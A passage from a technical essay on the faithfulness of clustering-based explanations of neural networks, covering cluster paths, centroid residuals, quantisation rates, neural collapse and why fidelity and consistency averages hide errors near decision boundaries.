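The images are distributed very unevenly across paths. The 1,000 most common paths cover 47% of the images, while the other 53% are spread over 27,712 paths, or roughly three images per path. For about half of the sample, then, a user has very few examples from which to infer what the images on a path have in common. The consistency of these paths would also be hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on explanations that repeat.

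The final layer is also coarse, with 100 clusters for 1,000 classes. Someone who guesses one class per final cluster can name at most 100 classes, and will be right at most 10% of the time if the network predicts all classes about equally often. The earlier steps of the path add information, but much of it concerns colours, textures and backgrounds. A path may show that the network detected an insect without showing what separates one species from another.

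To name the clusters, Kroeger and Bindschaedler showed GPT-4o-mini, a language model, grids of images from paths that differ at one layer and asked it what set each group apart. Its answers for the earliest block included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones." These labels describe the images, but nobody checked whether changing the hue would change the network's prediction.

### Soft assignments

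An earlier method keeps some of the information that a single cluster number loses. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, give each image a probability of belonging to every cluster. They train a small network to compress each chosen layer's representation to 20 numbers, place 15 centroids in the compressed space and assign higher probabilities to nearer centroids. For each cluster they also record how common each class is among the training images in it. The layer's prediction is then

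p(class | image) = Σ p(class | cluster) × p(cluster | image)

with the sum running over all clusters. They average the predictions of the chosen layers to get a surrogate for the whole network.

Suppose one cluster is 90% cats and another is 20% cats. An image with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for these clusters gets a cat probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. An image with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets 0.585. Assigning each image only to its nearest cluster would give 0.9 for both and hide that the second is almost on the border between the two clusters. However, Liu and Arık chose a setting that pushes most of the probability onto one cluster, so their version keeps less of this information than it could.

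| Task | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 0.869 | 0.845 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Unlike purity, these fidelity scores are evidence about faithfulness. The surrogate's prediction differs from the network's on about one in 13 test images for CIFAR-10 and nearly four in ten for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 task has twice as many classes, and the network is also much less accurate on it, so it's unclear which of these caused the drop in fidelity.

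The surrogate's fidelity was 1.0 on CIFAR-10's training images, and errors appeared only on new images. The 90% fidelity for cluster paths could also be lower on new photographs, because Kroeger and Bindschaedler seem to have trained and tested their forest on images from the network's own training set.

### Letting the network decide where to split

In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) had already clustered a network's layers with k-means and traced "decision paths" through the clusters. They suggest reading the network as a machine that moves from one discrete state to the next. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros, and each path corresponded to a style of writing. One cluster contained mostly images classified as sixes, but also a few classified as zeros. İrsoy and Alpaydın treat these few as rare exceptions. Even so, they show on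 a small scale that images in the same cluster can get different predictions.

Researchers have interpreted recurrent networks as *finite automata* since the 1990s. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for which state comes next after each symbol, and it accepts or rejects a sequence after reading it. A recurrent network also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but its state is a list of numbers that it updates after each symbol. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, grouped these network states and made each group a state of an automaton. The automaton can classify new sequences by itself, so researchers can compare it directly with the network.

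Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, criticise this approach because it fixes the groups before extraction starts and cannot detect when they are too coarse. Their algorithm starts with every state in one group and splits a group only when the network's behaviour requires it.

Suppose a network trained to accept balanced parentheses reaches states in the same cell after reading "(" and "((". Adding ")" gives "()", which the network accepts, and "(()", which it rejects. An automaton that treats the two states as one can't reproduce both results, so the algorithm puts them in separate cells. In parallel, a learning procedure builds candidate automata, and the algorithm searches for strings on which a candidate and the current cells give different results. When it finds one, it runs the network on that string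 and corrects either the candidate or the cells, depending on which was wrong.

Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. These automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings and handled parentheses nested eight deep. K-means, with up to 100 clusters, produced only automata that roughly handled parentheses nested three deep and accepted some unbalanced strings. On a network trained to recognise email addresses, the k-means automaton rejected every string.

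Weiss and colleagues' own method did not explain the email network either. After nearly three minutes, it produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. They suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. The search still revealed that the network accepted "25.net" as an email address, despite its perfect accuracy on the training and test sets.

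Cluster paths have the weakness that Weiss and colleagues criticise, because k-means places the borders between cells without using the network's predictions. Choosing the number of clusters by fidelity is only a partial check on this.

### Concepts and prototypes

Another method forms the clusters first and then tests how much each one influences predictions. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut images of one class into segments, run each segment through the network and group the resulting representations with k-means. They drop segments far from their cluster's centroid as outliers. Each group, such as pictures of wheels, is a candidate concept. A concept's importance is the share of the class's images whose score for that class rises when their representations move slightly in the concept's direction.

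Ghorbani and colleagues evaluated plausibility and influence separately. Thirty people asked to find the odd one out among six images were right 99% of the time with the method's concepts and 97% of the time with human-labelled ones. This shows that the groups look coherent, but not that the network uses them. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right, which is stronger evidence of influence. Surprisingly, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of 50 training images that the researchers inspected.

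Researchers can also choose the number of clusters for readability. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides activations into five clusters and describes each with a combination of concepts. Adding more clusters mostly repeated the same descriptions, with lower scores on average. Stopping at five is a sensible way to avoid repetition, but activations that share a description could still affect the model's prediction differently.

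A more recent method, from *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026), explains how a language model classified a text by comparing each of the text's sentences with a set of *prototypes*, or typical examples. In the paper's example, a sentence about a spotless hotel room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype. The prototype's weight for a positive review is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.87 to the positive score. The prototypes start as k-means centroids and then move during training to match the language model's predictions. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, average agreement with those predictions was 89.7% with fixed prototypes and 90.9% with trained ones.

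The average across four models and four datasets was 89.6%. Wei and colleagues present their explanations as faithful to the model's internal reasoning, which is a stronger claim than this number supports. The sentence representations come from a separate encoder, and the surrogate learns from the language model's outputs and from scores of how much each word influenced them. The surrogate never clusters the language model's own activations, so its prototypes needn't correspond to anything inside that model.

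An explanation built from a model's own activations can still be unfaithful if it consists of averages. *Representations in Motion* (2026) studies how language models' activations change from layer to layer, including when the models follow instructions to lie. It first measures activations relative to the centroids of groups of prompts and finds a rotation across the layers. The researchers consider this analysis too coarse to show how a model processes any particular prompt, so they also track the activations of individual prompts.

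## What a centroid keeps and what it discards

A cluster path replaces each representation with the nearest centroid. If *h* is the representation and *c* is the centroid, the missing part is the *residual* r = h − c, so

h = c + r

The residual's length is the input's distance from its cluster's centroid, and its direction shows how the input differs from the average member. A user who sees only the cluster number knows neither. They also can't tell how the cluster is spread out, because a tight ball of points and a long thin streak can have the same centroid.

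### Length and direction

For a linear readout, the score splits in the same way as the representation:

w·h + b = (w·c + b) + w·r

The part in brackets is the centroid's score, which is the same for every input in the cell. Replacing *h* with *c* removes only w·r from the score.

The size of w·r depends on the residual's direction as well as its length. With w = (3, 4), as in the earlier examples:

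| Residual | Length | Direction | w·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | along *w* | 2.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | partly along *w* | 3 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | across *w* | 0 |

The last residual is ten times as long as the first but has no effect on the score. In the substitution test on images B, C and D, the shared centroid scored 0.67. C's residual was only 0.42 long, but it pointed along *w* closely enough to contribute −1.67, so removing it changed C's label.

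With more than two classes, each pair has its own direction, the difference between the two classes' weights. Five classes make ten pairs, but all ten directions can be built from four. The layer before the class scores in Kroeger and Bindschaedler's hair-colour network has 64 dimensions, so at least 60 of them have no influence on which class scores highest. A summary of that layer could discard most of the residual without changing the predicted class, provided it kept the part in the span of those four directions.

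Earlier layers have no fixed *w*. The score's gradient can replace it when the residual is short, but a long residual may cross folds in the boundary that the gradient doesn't capture.

K-means has no way of knowing which part to keep. It looks for the centroids that minimise the total squared length of the residuals, and it treats all directions alike. Suppose four images have the representations (−5, 1), (−5, −1), (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the readout predicts "cat" whenever the second number is positive. The first number might record how bright the background is. There are two natural ways to form two clusters:

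| Clusters | Centroids | Total squared residual | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark and bright backgrounds | (−5, 0) and (5, 0) | 4 | 0.5 |
| cats and dogs | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 100 | 1 |

The first split has a within-cluster sum of squares 25 times smaller than the second, so k-means selects it. Both of its centroids lie exactly on the decision boundary, so they carry no information about the prediction.

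A robustness test suggests that something similar happens in the hair-colour network. Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted photographs by up to 5% and rescaled them by up to 10%. The images kept 78% of their cluster assignments, averaged over the four layers, while the network's accuracy was 92%. That accuracy starts at 100% for unaltered images, so it probably measures agreement with the network's original predictions. If so, 22% of the assignments changed but only 8% of the predictions did. The researchers interpret the gap as an early warning that the network's internals are drifting, but it could also mean that many borders between cells are largely unrelated to the prediction.

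### Why more centroids help slowly

The obvious remedy is to use more centroids. Mathematicians call the replacement of points by the nearest of K representatives *quantisation*, and they know how fast the error falls as K grows. The result is Zador's theorem, which *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) describes as the central one in classical quantisation. With the best possible placement of the centroids and a large K,

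typical residual length ≈ A × K^(−1/d)

where *d* is the number of dimensions and A depends on how the data are distributed. *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) gives the conditions: the distribution must not be concentrated entirely on a set of zero volume, such as a thin surface, and its tails must not be too heavy.

The exponent comes from geometry. Halving the width of the cells takes four times as many cells in a square, eight times as many in a cube, and 2^d times as many in *d* dimensions.

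| Dimensions | Centroids needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 4 times |
| 5 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 1,048,576 times |

*Sharp rate for the dual quantization problem* (2010) calls this dependence on *d* the curse of dimensionality. In 20 dimensions, increasing the number of centroids from 5 to 15 shortens the typical residual by about 5%. Halving it would take more than 5 million centroids, but Kroeger and Bindschaedler had 10,000 images to cluster.

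The relevant *d* can be much smaller than the number of entries in the representation. If a layer's 64 numbers always lie close to a curved surface with 20 dimensions, 20 is a better value for *d* than 64. *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (2007) notes that the error falls faster for distributions confined to such thin sets, and that researchers have defined a "quantization dimension" from the rate at which it falls. The 20 here is only an illustration, since the value would have to be estimated for each layer of each network.

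The theorem is also of little use for the first few centroids. If the representations form five separate lumps, the error drops sharply until each lump has a centroid, then declines slowly. The theorem assumes the best arrangement of centroids, but k-means can settle on a worse one.

Combining several coarse descriptions makes an explanation longer, but it gives a user less to learn than describing every cell separately. Cutting each of 20 axes into two intervals gives 2^20 cells, but a user needs to learn only 40 intervals. For data spread evenly over a cube, the same 2007 work shows that this axis-by-axis method has the same rate of decline as the best possible placement. A cluster path also combines coarse descriptions, one per layer, and sparse feature dictionaries go further by describing a representation as a sum of several vectors.

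### The loss measured on hair colour

On the five-class hair task, the fidelity of Kroeger and Bindschaedler's random forest shows how well clustering preserves the network's output. The four layers they clustered have 4,096, 128, 64 and 5 numbers.

| Clusters given to the forest | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 5 at the final layer only | 71% |
| 5 at each of the three earlier layers | 78% |
| 5 at every layer | 81% |
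| 10 at the final layer | 88% |
| 15 at the final layer | about 90% |

Beyond 15 clusters, fidelity barely improved. The last two rows are ambiguous because the paper's results section plots the plateau for the final layer alone, while its discussion attributes the 90% to refining the full path. If the plot is right, ten clusters at the final layer alone did better than five at every layer, and it's unclear what the earlier layers would add.

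The 71% is the most informative figure because the five class scores at the final layer are enough to determine the prediction without error, by picking the highest. The forest had thousands of training images and only five possible inputs, so it should have learned the most common prediction in each cluster almost perfectly. Clustering therefore accounts for almost all of the missing 29%.

It may seem odd that five clusters of class scores don't line up with five classes. The reason is that k-means groups scores by how close they are, while the prediction depends only on which one is highest. Take four images with scores for two classes:

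| Image | Cat score | Dog score | Prediction | K-means cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | −10 | cat | 1 |
| Q | 8 | −8 | cat | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 | cat | 2 |
| S | 0 | 1 | dog | 2 |

K-means separates the confident predictions from the uncertain ones and puts R and S in the same cluster. That cluster's centroid is (0.5, 0.5), an exact tie. K-means can also waste clusters on differences that don't affect the prediction. For example, adding 3 to every score moves the point a long way but leaves the prediction unchanged. If some hair colours are rare, k-means may also split a common class between several centroids and assign two rare classes to a single one.

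The 71% also limits the consistency of the final clusters. If every cluster had 71% of one prediction and an even mix of the other four, consistency would be 0.71² + 4 × 0.0725², or about 0.53. It could be as high as 0.71 if some clusters were pure and others evenly split between two classes. Either way, the final cluster alone is a poor guide to whether the network treats two images alike. Kroeger and Bindschaedler don't compare these scores with the fidelity of always guessing the most common hair colour, which would show how much the clusters add.

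They attribute the ceiling near 90% to the information lost in clustering. That loss can't set a hard limit at the final layer, because fine enough clusters of the class scores would bring fidelity close to 100%. More likely, fidelity keeps rising as clusters are added, but too slowly to see. The five scores span at most five dimensions, so halving the typical residual could take up to 32 times as many clusters, or 480 instead of 15. The forest's test set also had only about 2,000 images, so a change of about one percentage point could be due to chance.

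The network had also trained on these images, but its accuracy was only slightly lower on test images (87% versus 90%), so fidelity on new photographs is probably not much lower.

### Neural collapse

Under some conditions, training removes the residual by itself. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image classifier on seven standard datasets and kept going long after the networks had classified practically every training image correctly. During this late stage, they observed four changes in the last layer, which they named *neural collapse*:

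1. The representations of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles. Three classes form an equilateral triangle.
3. The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The first change makes *r* vanish, provided each class has one centroid at its mean. The fourth makes the borders between cells coincide with the decision boundary, and it follows from the others. Write μ_i for the mean of class *i*, with both μ_i and *h* measured from the overall mean. Then

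‖h − μ_i‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 μ_i·h + ‖μ_i‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the means have equal length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest μ_i·h. Since the weights are aligned with the means, its class also has the highest score.

According to *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023), margins grow during the same stage until all representations have converged to their class centres.

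A centroid is a perfect substitute for a fully collapsed representation, but it explains very little. After full collapse, saying that an image is nearest to the cat centroid only restates that the network classifies it as a cat. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) illustrates how much information collapse removes. If a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, and its representations collapse to two points, nobody could recover the original ten kinds from those points with more than 20% accuracy. A user could learn from the nearest centroid which group the network chose, but not which features led to that choice.

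Collapse also requires a network to fit its training data almost perfectly. The hair-colour network got only 90% of its training images right, so it had not reached the stage that Papyan and colleagues studied. There was little reason to expect five clusters to match its five classes.

### Collapse on new images

Users need to know whether collapse extends to images that the network hasn't seen. Papyan and colleagues computed the class means from training images and applied the nearest-mean rule to test images. As training went on, the share of test images on which the rule disagreed with the network tended to zero.

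Hui and colleagues found that the representations of test images do not collapse. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance appeared to approach zero on training images but not on test images. When they replaced the class means with k-means centroids fitted to the test images, which is closer to what a cluster path does, the remaining variance was smaller, but there was still no collapse. In further experiments on five datasets, test representations never collapsed around their class means, and even the training representations kept some spread on three of them.

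A test image can lie far from its class mean and still be closer to it than to any other, especially if most of its difference from that mean is perpendicular to the directions that separate the classes. Class means may therefore reproduce nearly every label on new images but lose each image's distance from the decision boundary, so they would not show which images came close to getting a different label.

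Cluster paths have a further problem because they include earlier layers. In a preliminary experiment with a small network for handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer least. If this pattern holds generally, centroids discard more at the start of a path than at the end.

### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, because it predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) and each token in its vocabulary is a class. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) point out that this task breaks all the usual conditions for neural collapse. They trained models on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple stories, with 29,233 tokens but at most 1,024 numbers per representation. Some tokens are far more common than others, and training normally stops long before the model fits its data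 perfectly. Identical contexts can also have different continuations. For example, more than half of the text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of these continue with a comma.

Even so, Wu and Papyan found that larger models and longer training brought the representations closer to collapse and improved agreement with the nearest-mean rule. One of their measures can mislead because it depends on the scale of the representations. It divides the spread within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means, so doubling every representation cuts it to a quarter without changing how well the classes separate. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, reports that a measure of this kind produced a spurious trend with model size in an earlier version of his work. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule doesn't have this scaling problem.

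*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) also found that the spread within classes fell during training, in small transformers that learned to predict the next token. The picture is very different in models pretrained on ordinary text. Abrahao measured 14 of them, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He grouped representations by the token that came next, then used k-means to sort the tokens' means into ten categories. This splits the total variance exactly into three parts, as in these four models:

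| Model | Between categories | Between tokens in a category | Within a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.4% | 5.1% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.6% | 3.6% | 68.8% |

Replacing each representation with the mean for its next token would discard the variance within tokens (the last column). Using the ten category means would discard all the variance within categories (the last two columns), which is about 94% of the total in Pythia-6.9B. K-means applied directly to the representations could keep somewhat more, because it would choose its groups to minimise the residuals. GPT-2 XL is an outlier whose category means lie almost along a single line. In the other 13 models, the variance within tokens was 79–91% of the total, with no consistent trend as model size increased.

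Longer training did not steadily shrink the residuals. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. It partly recovered in only four of the six model sizes.

Abrahao argues that the variance within categories stores context and is not a sign of unfinished training. If a model has to choose between two words based on context, its representations must vary with that context, or the readout would always give the two words the same relative odds. He proves that, for categories of two tokens, this variance must be at least proportional to the information that context provides about the choice. About 60% of the models' prediction loss came from choosing among tokens within the ten categories, so a category centroid leaves out distinctions that matter a great deal to the output.

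Percentages of variance don't measure how much of the prediction a centroid loses. Across the models Abrahao tested, how much context mattered for choosing among a category's tokens tracked the spread between the tokens' means, not the category's total variance. That spread makes up only 4–13% of the variance in most of the models.

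## Why inputs near a boundary can share a misleading explanation

Discarding a residual is most likely to matter near the decision boundary, where a small change in the representation can flip the prediction. Clustering also creates borders between cells, and the explanation changes when an input crosses one. These borders depend on where the centroids are, while the decision boundary depends on the model's weights, so there is no reason for them to coincide outside special cases such as full neural collapse.

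### Five inputs and two centroids

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and k-means has placed centroids at P = (0, 0) and Q = (4, 0). The cell boundary is the line h₁ = 2, halfway between them. The model predicts class 1 when the score h₁ + 3h₂ − 1 is positive and class 0 when it is negative. The weight vector is w = (1, 3), with length ‖w‖ = √10 ≈ 3.16, so the margin is the absolute value of the score divided by 3.16.

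| Input | Representation | Nearest centroid | Score | Predicted class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | P | −0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | (−3, 0) | P | −4 | 0 | 1.26 |
| C | (0.5, 0.3) | P | 0.4 | 1 | 0.13 |
| D | (1.9, 0) | P | 0.9 | 1 | 0.28 |
| E | (2.1, 0) | Q | 1.1 | 1 | 0.35 |

P scores −1 (class 0), and Q scores 3 (class 1). The decision boundary crosses the cell boundary at a steep angle at (2, −⅓), so both cells contain points of both classes.

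A and B show an error that one could call *hidden closeness*. They get the same explanation and the same prediction, but moving A by (0.05, 0.15) puts it on the decision boundary, while B has to move eight times as far. The explanation doesn't show this difference. A is also much closer to P than B is, so a user who assumes that typical members of a cluster have the most secure predictions would wrongly conclude that A's prediction is more secure than B's.

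The hair-colour path 2→2→4→2, which Kroeger and Bindschaedler examined, may be a real case. It contains eight images of people with very light brown hair and the same hairstyle. The network classified all eight as blond, but four have a different label in the dataset. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suspect that the images are mislabelled or ambiguous. If the hair colour is ambiguous, some of these images are probably close to the boundary between blond and brown, but the path is the same for an image near the boundary as for one far from it.

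C gets P's explanation but is on the wrong side of the decision boundary, because P is in class 0 and the model puts C in class 1. The boundary runs between C and A, which are only 0.3 apart. D is also on the wrong side, although it is much further from P.

D and E show a *false difference*. They are 0.2 apart, and the model puts both in class 1, with scores of 0.9 and 1.1. But the cell boundary runs between them, so they get different explanations. Replacing each with its cell's centroid changes the scores to −1 and 3, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 4. A user who compared typical images from the two cells might find an obvious contrast and conclude that it affects how the model treats D and E.

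Different explanations for the same prediction can both be correct. A model may classify one photograph as a cat because of the ears and another because of the whiskers. But the difference between the explanations for inputs D and E is false, because their representations are almost identical and the model's score changes smoothly from one to the other.

Consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, detects only the wrong-side error. A and B get the same prediction, so consistency doesn't fall when their explanation hides how close they are to the boundary. D and E have different explanations, so consistency never compares them. Fidelity also misses the problem with A and B, since it counts only predicted classes. An explainer could therefore score perfectly on both measures without showing users how secure a prediction is.

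A winding decision boundary can also give nearby inputs different explanations. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical patients with similar cholesterol levels and sodium intake who get the same diagnosis from a model. The explanation ranks the two features by how fast the model's output changes with each of them. The decision boundary near these patients is very winding, so cholesterol can come first for one patient and sodium for the other. This looks like the case of D and E, but here the model does respond differently around the two patients, so each ranking may be accurate for its own patient but would be misleading if applied to the other.

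Hill and colleagues use this idea to measure how informative one input's explanation is about another's. They measure the distance between points on the decision boundary near each input, following the boundary instead of a straight line. The two distances are equal if the boundary is flat, but the route along a winding boundary is longer. Their similarity score falls as this route gets longer, and they prove that bending a flat piece of the boundary always lowers the score. A shared explanation relies on inputs in the same cluster being informative about each other, but k-means assigns inputs to clusters using only their straight-line distances to the centroids.

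### When a missing residual flips the prediction

For a linear readout, the centroid's score equals the input's score minus w·r, where r is the residual. Replacing the input with its centroid therefore puts it on the wrong side of the boundary exactly when w·r has the same sign as the input's score and is larger in magnitude.

C's score is 0.4 and its w·r is 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.4, so replacing C with P lowers the score to 0.4 − 1.4 = −1 and changes the class. A's score is −0.5 and its w·r is 0.5. Because the score and w·r have opposite signs, the replacement moves A further into class 0.

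Dividing by ‖w‖ turns this into a comparison of distances. The class changes only if the part of the residual that points along *w*, away from the decision boundary, is longer than the margin. An input whose whole residual is shorter than its margin therefore keeps its class, whatever the residual's direction. None of the five inputs meets this condition. A, B and E keep their class only because their residuals happen to point toward the boundary or have only a small part along *w*.

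We can roughly estimate how quickly the risk falls with distance from the boundary by assuming that the part of the residual along *w* is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, and doesn't depend on the margin.

| Margin | Share of inputs whose class changes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 *s* | 31% |
| 1 *s* | 16% |
| 2 *s* | 2% |
| 3 *s* | 0.1% |

Under these assumptions, the substitution is no better than chance for inputs on the decision boundary and causes almost no errors for inputs three standard deviations away. The assumptions are most reasonable when the cells are small compared with the overall spread of the data. In large cells such as those of P and Q, an input far from the boundary can also have a long residual, as D does compared with C, so errors can occur further out.

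Smaller cells reduce wrong-side errors but create more places where a false difference can occur. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line 10 units long, divided into equal cells with a centroid in the middle of each. The decision boundary crosses the line once, so only the cell containing the crossing can mix the two classes, and inputs on the wrong side fill at most half of that cell.

| Cells | Largest possible share on the wrong side | Cell boundaries | Inputs within 0.1 of a cell boundary |
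|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 18% |

With ten cells, at most one in 20 inputs is on the wrong side, but nearly one in five is so close to a cell boundary that a tiny change could give it a different explanation. A cluster path has cell boundaries at every chosen layer, and crossing any of them changes the path.

### How averages hide the errors

Suppose a cell contains 1,000 inputs and the model puts 900 of them in class 0 and 100 in class 1. Someone who explains an input by pointing to its cellmates is implying that the model treats them alike. For an input in the majority, this is true of about 90% of the cellmates. For one in the minority, it is true of about 10%. The average over all 1,000 inputs is

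0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

so a consistency of 0.82, which looks respectable, can include a group of inputs for which the shared explanation is nearly always misleading. Always guessing the cell's most common class would be right for 90% of the inputs overall, but for none of the 100 in the minority.

The single-input version of consistency from Dasgupta and colleagues identifies the minority here, because its members score 0.1. But every member of the majority scores 0.9, however close it is to the decision boundary, so even a separate score for each input can't distinguish A from B.

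Fidelity has a similar problem. Suppose that predictions made from an explanation match the model's on all of 9,000 inputs far from the decision boundary, but on only half of 1,000 inputs near it. The overall fidelity is

(9,000 + 500) / 10,000 = 95%

although the explanation does no better than a coin toss near the boundary. How bad an overall figure of 95% could be depends on how many inputs are near the boundary. If all of the errors occur there, the calculation gives:

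| Share of inputs near the boundary | Fidelity on those inputs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |

The best fidelity reported for cluster paths on the hair-colour task was about 90%, but this average doesn't show how fidelity varies with distance from the boundary. If the mistakes were evenly spread, fidelity would also be about 90% for borderline images. If they all fell among the fifth of images with the smallest margins, fidelity would be about 50% there and 100% elsewhere.

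Like consistency, fidelity also depends on which inputs people want explained. In the example with 10,000 inputs, raising the share near the boundary from 10% to 40% would lower fidelity from 95% to 80%, even with the same model and explanations. An appeals office that reviews only disputed decisions might well see a mix like this.

### Cluster paths under noise and rotation

The shifted and rescaled hair-colour photographs were part of a larger set of robustness tests, which offer some evidence that the two kinds of boundary do not coincide in a real network. Kroeger and Bindschaedler recorded *path agreement*, the share of layers at which an image stays in the same cluster, averaged over all images, and the network's accuracy, which again probably means agreement with its original predictions.

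Under random pixel noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.10, path agreement stayed at 97% or more and accuracy at 99% or more. At 0.25 they were 90% and 93%, so the paths were changing only slightly faster than the predictions. The gap widened between 0.25 and 0.50, as about a third of the cluster assignments changed while accuracy stayed above 85%. With still stronger noise, path agreement fell below 40% and accuracy to 73%.

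Rotating, rescaling and shifting the photographs produced a clearer gap. With all three at their maximum, path agreement was 77% and accuracy was 90%. Shifting alone lowered path agreement to 81%, and adding a 10° rotation made almost no difference. The paper's text gives 78% for a 10° rotation with maximum rescaling, but its table gives 87% for that combination, and the 78% belongs to shifting with rescaling.

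Path agreement and accuracy are not directly comparable, because path agreement counts layers and accuracy counts images. If 10% of the assignments change in a four-layer path, the share of images with a changed path could range from 10% (if each affected image changes cluster at every layer) to 40% (if each changes at only one). Subtracting the share of changed predictions from the share of changed assignments gives a minimum for the share of images whose path changed while their prediction stayed the same.

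| Change to the photographs | Assignments changed | Predictions changed | Path changed but prediction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 0.25 | 10% | 7% | at least 3% |
| Rotation by up to 10° | 8.4% | 3.7% | at least 4.7% |
| Rescaling by up to 10% | 9.2% | 4.5% | at least 4.7% |
| Shift by up to 5% | 19.4% | 8.9% | at least 10.5% |
| Rotation, rescaling and shift | 22.6% | 9.6% | at least 13.0% |

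With all three geometric changes, at least 13% of the images crossed a cell boundary at some layer without changing class. This fits the idea that many cell boundaries are unrelated to the prediction, but it doesn't prove that every crossing is a false difference in the sense of D and E. Shifting a face by 5% of the picture's width may move its representation a long way in an early layer, and later layers may then correct for the shift. In that case, the new path reflects a real change inside the network that doesn't affect the result. Telling the two cases apart would require measuring how far each representation moved.

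The tests provide less evidence about whether an explanation can hide an input's closeness to the decision boundary. This would happen with images that crossed the decision boundary without crossing any cell boundary, so that their predictions changed while their paths stayed the same. Kroeger and Bindschaedler report path agreement and accuracy as separate averages, which can't show how many such images there were. Path agreement would miss these images if it were used as an early warning.

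### Two warnings about two boundaries

Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that reducing a layer to a few centroids discards exact distances, so inputs near cluster boundaries may share a path despite subtle differences. In discussing the method's effects on society, they warn that losing these distances can also mislead users about decision boundaries, especially with too few clusters, and that this is a risk where safety or privacy is at stake.

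These warnings describe different problems. An input near a cell boundary is usually far from the cell's centroid, so the centroid represents it badly. But two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary don't share a path, however similar they are. The clearest case of hidden closeness in the worked example, A, is far from the cell boundary, at a distance of 1.5. A user who distrusted only the inputs near a cell boundary would check D and E and overlook A and C.

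Kroeger and Bindschaedler don't report how often paths are misleading near the decision boundary. Their main faithfulness results are overall fidelity scores, not broken down by margin. Breaking them down would take fairly little computation, because the network's class scores are already available. One could sort the test images by approximate margin at the last layer, divide them into ten equal groups and calculate fidelity for each.

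### Evidence on errors by margin

No published study appears to have measured how fidelity varies with distance from the decision boundary for any explainer, including surrogates, rules and clusters. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes fidelity calculated for a whole dataset, for each class, for individual rules, or in the neighbourhood of one input. Calculating it for each class helps when one class is rare, but none of these versions sorts inputs by their distance from the boundary. The claim that explanations fail mostly near the boundary therefore rests on geometry and a few related experiments.

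The closest of these concerns simplified networks, not explanations. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, split a classifier into one component per class, remove half of each component's units, and predict the class whose component gives the highest score. They argue that overall accuracy is a poor test of such a simplification, because two models can have similar accuracy and quite different decision boundaries. So they compare the simplified network with the original only on the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest class scores. (This gap stands in for the margin.)

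Lee and colleagues applied this to a small language model trained to sort texts into topics. On a 14-class dataset, the simplified network disagreed with the original on 5.2% of these low-margin inputs. On a four-class set of news articles, it disagreed on 21.3%. Despite this, the two networks' overall agreement on the news articles would be nearly 96% if they agreed on all the others. The main results don't cover inputs with larger margins, so they don't show whether disagreement was lower there.

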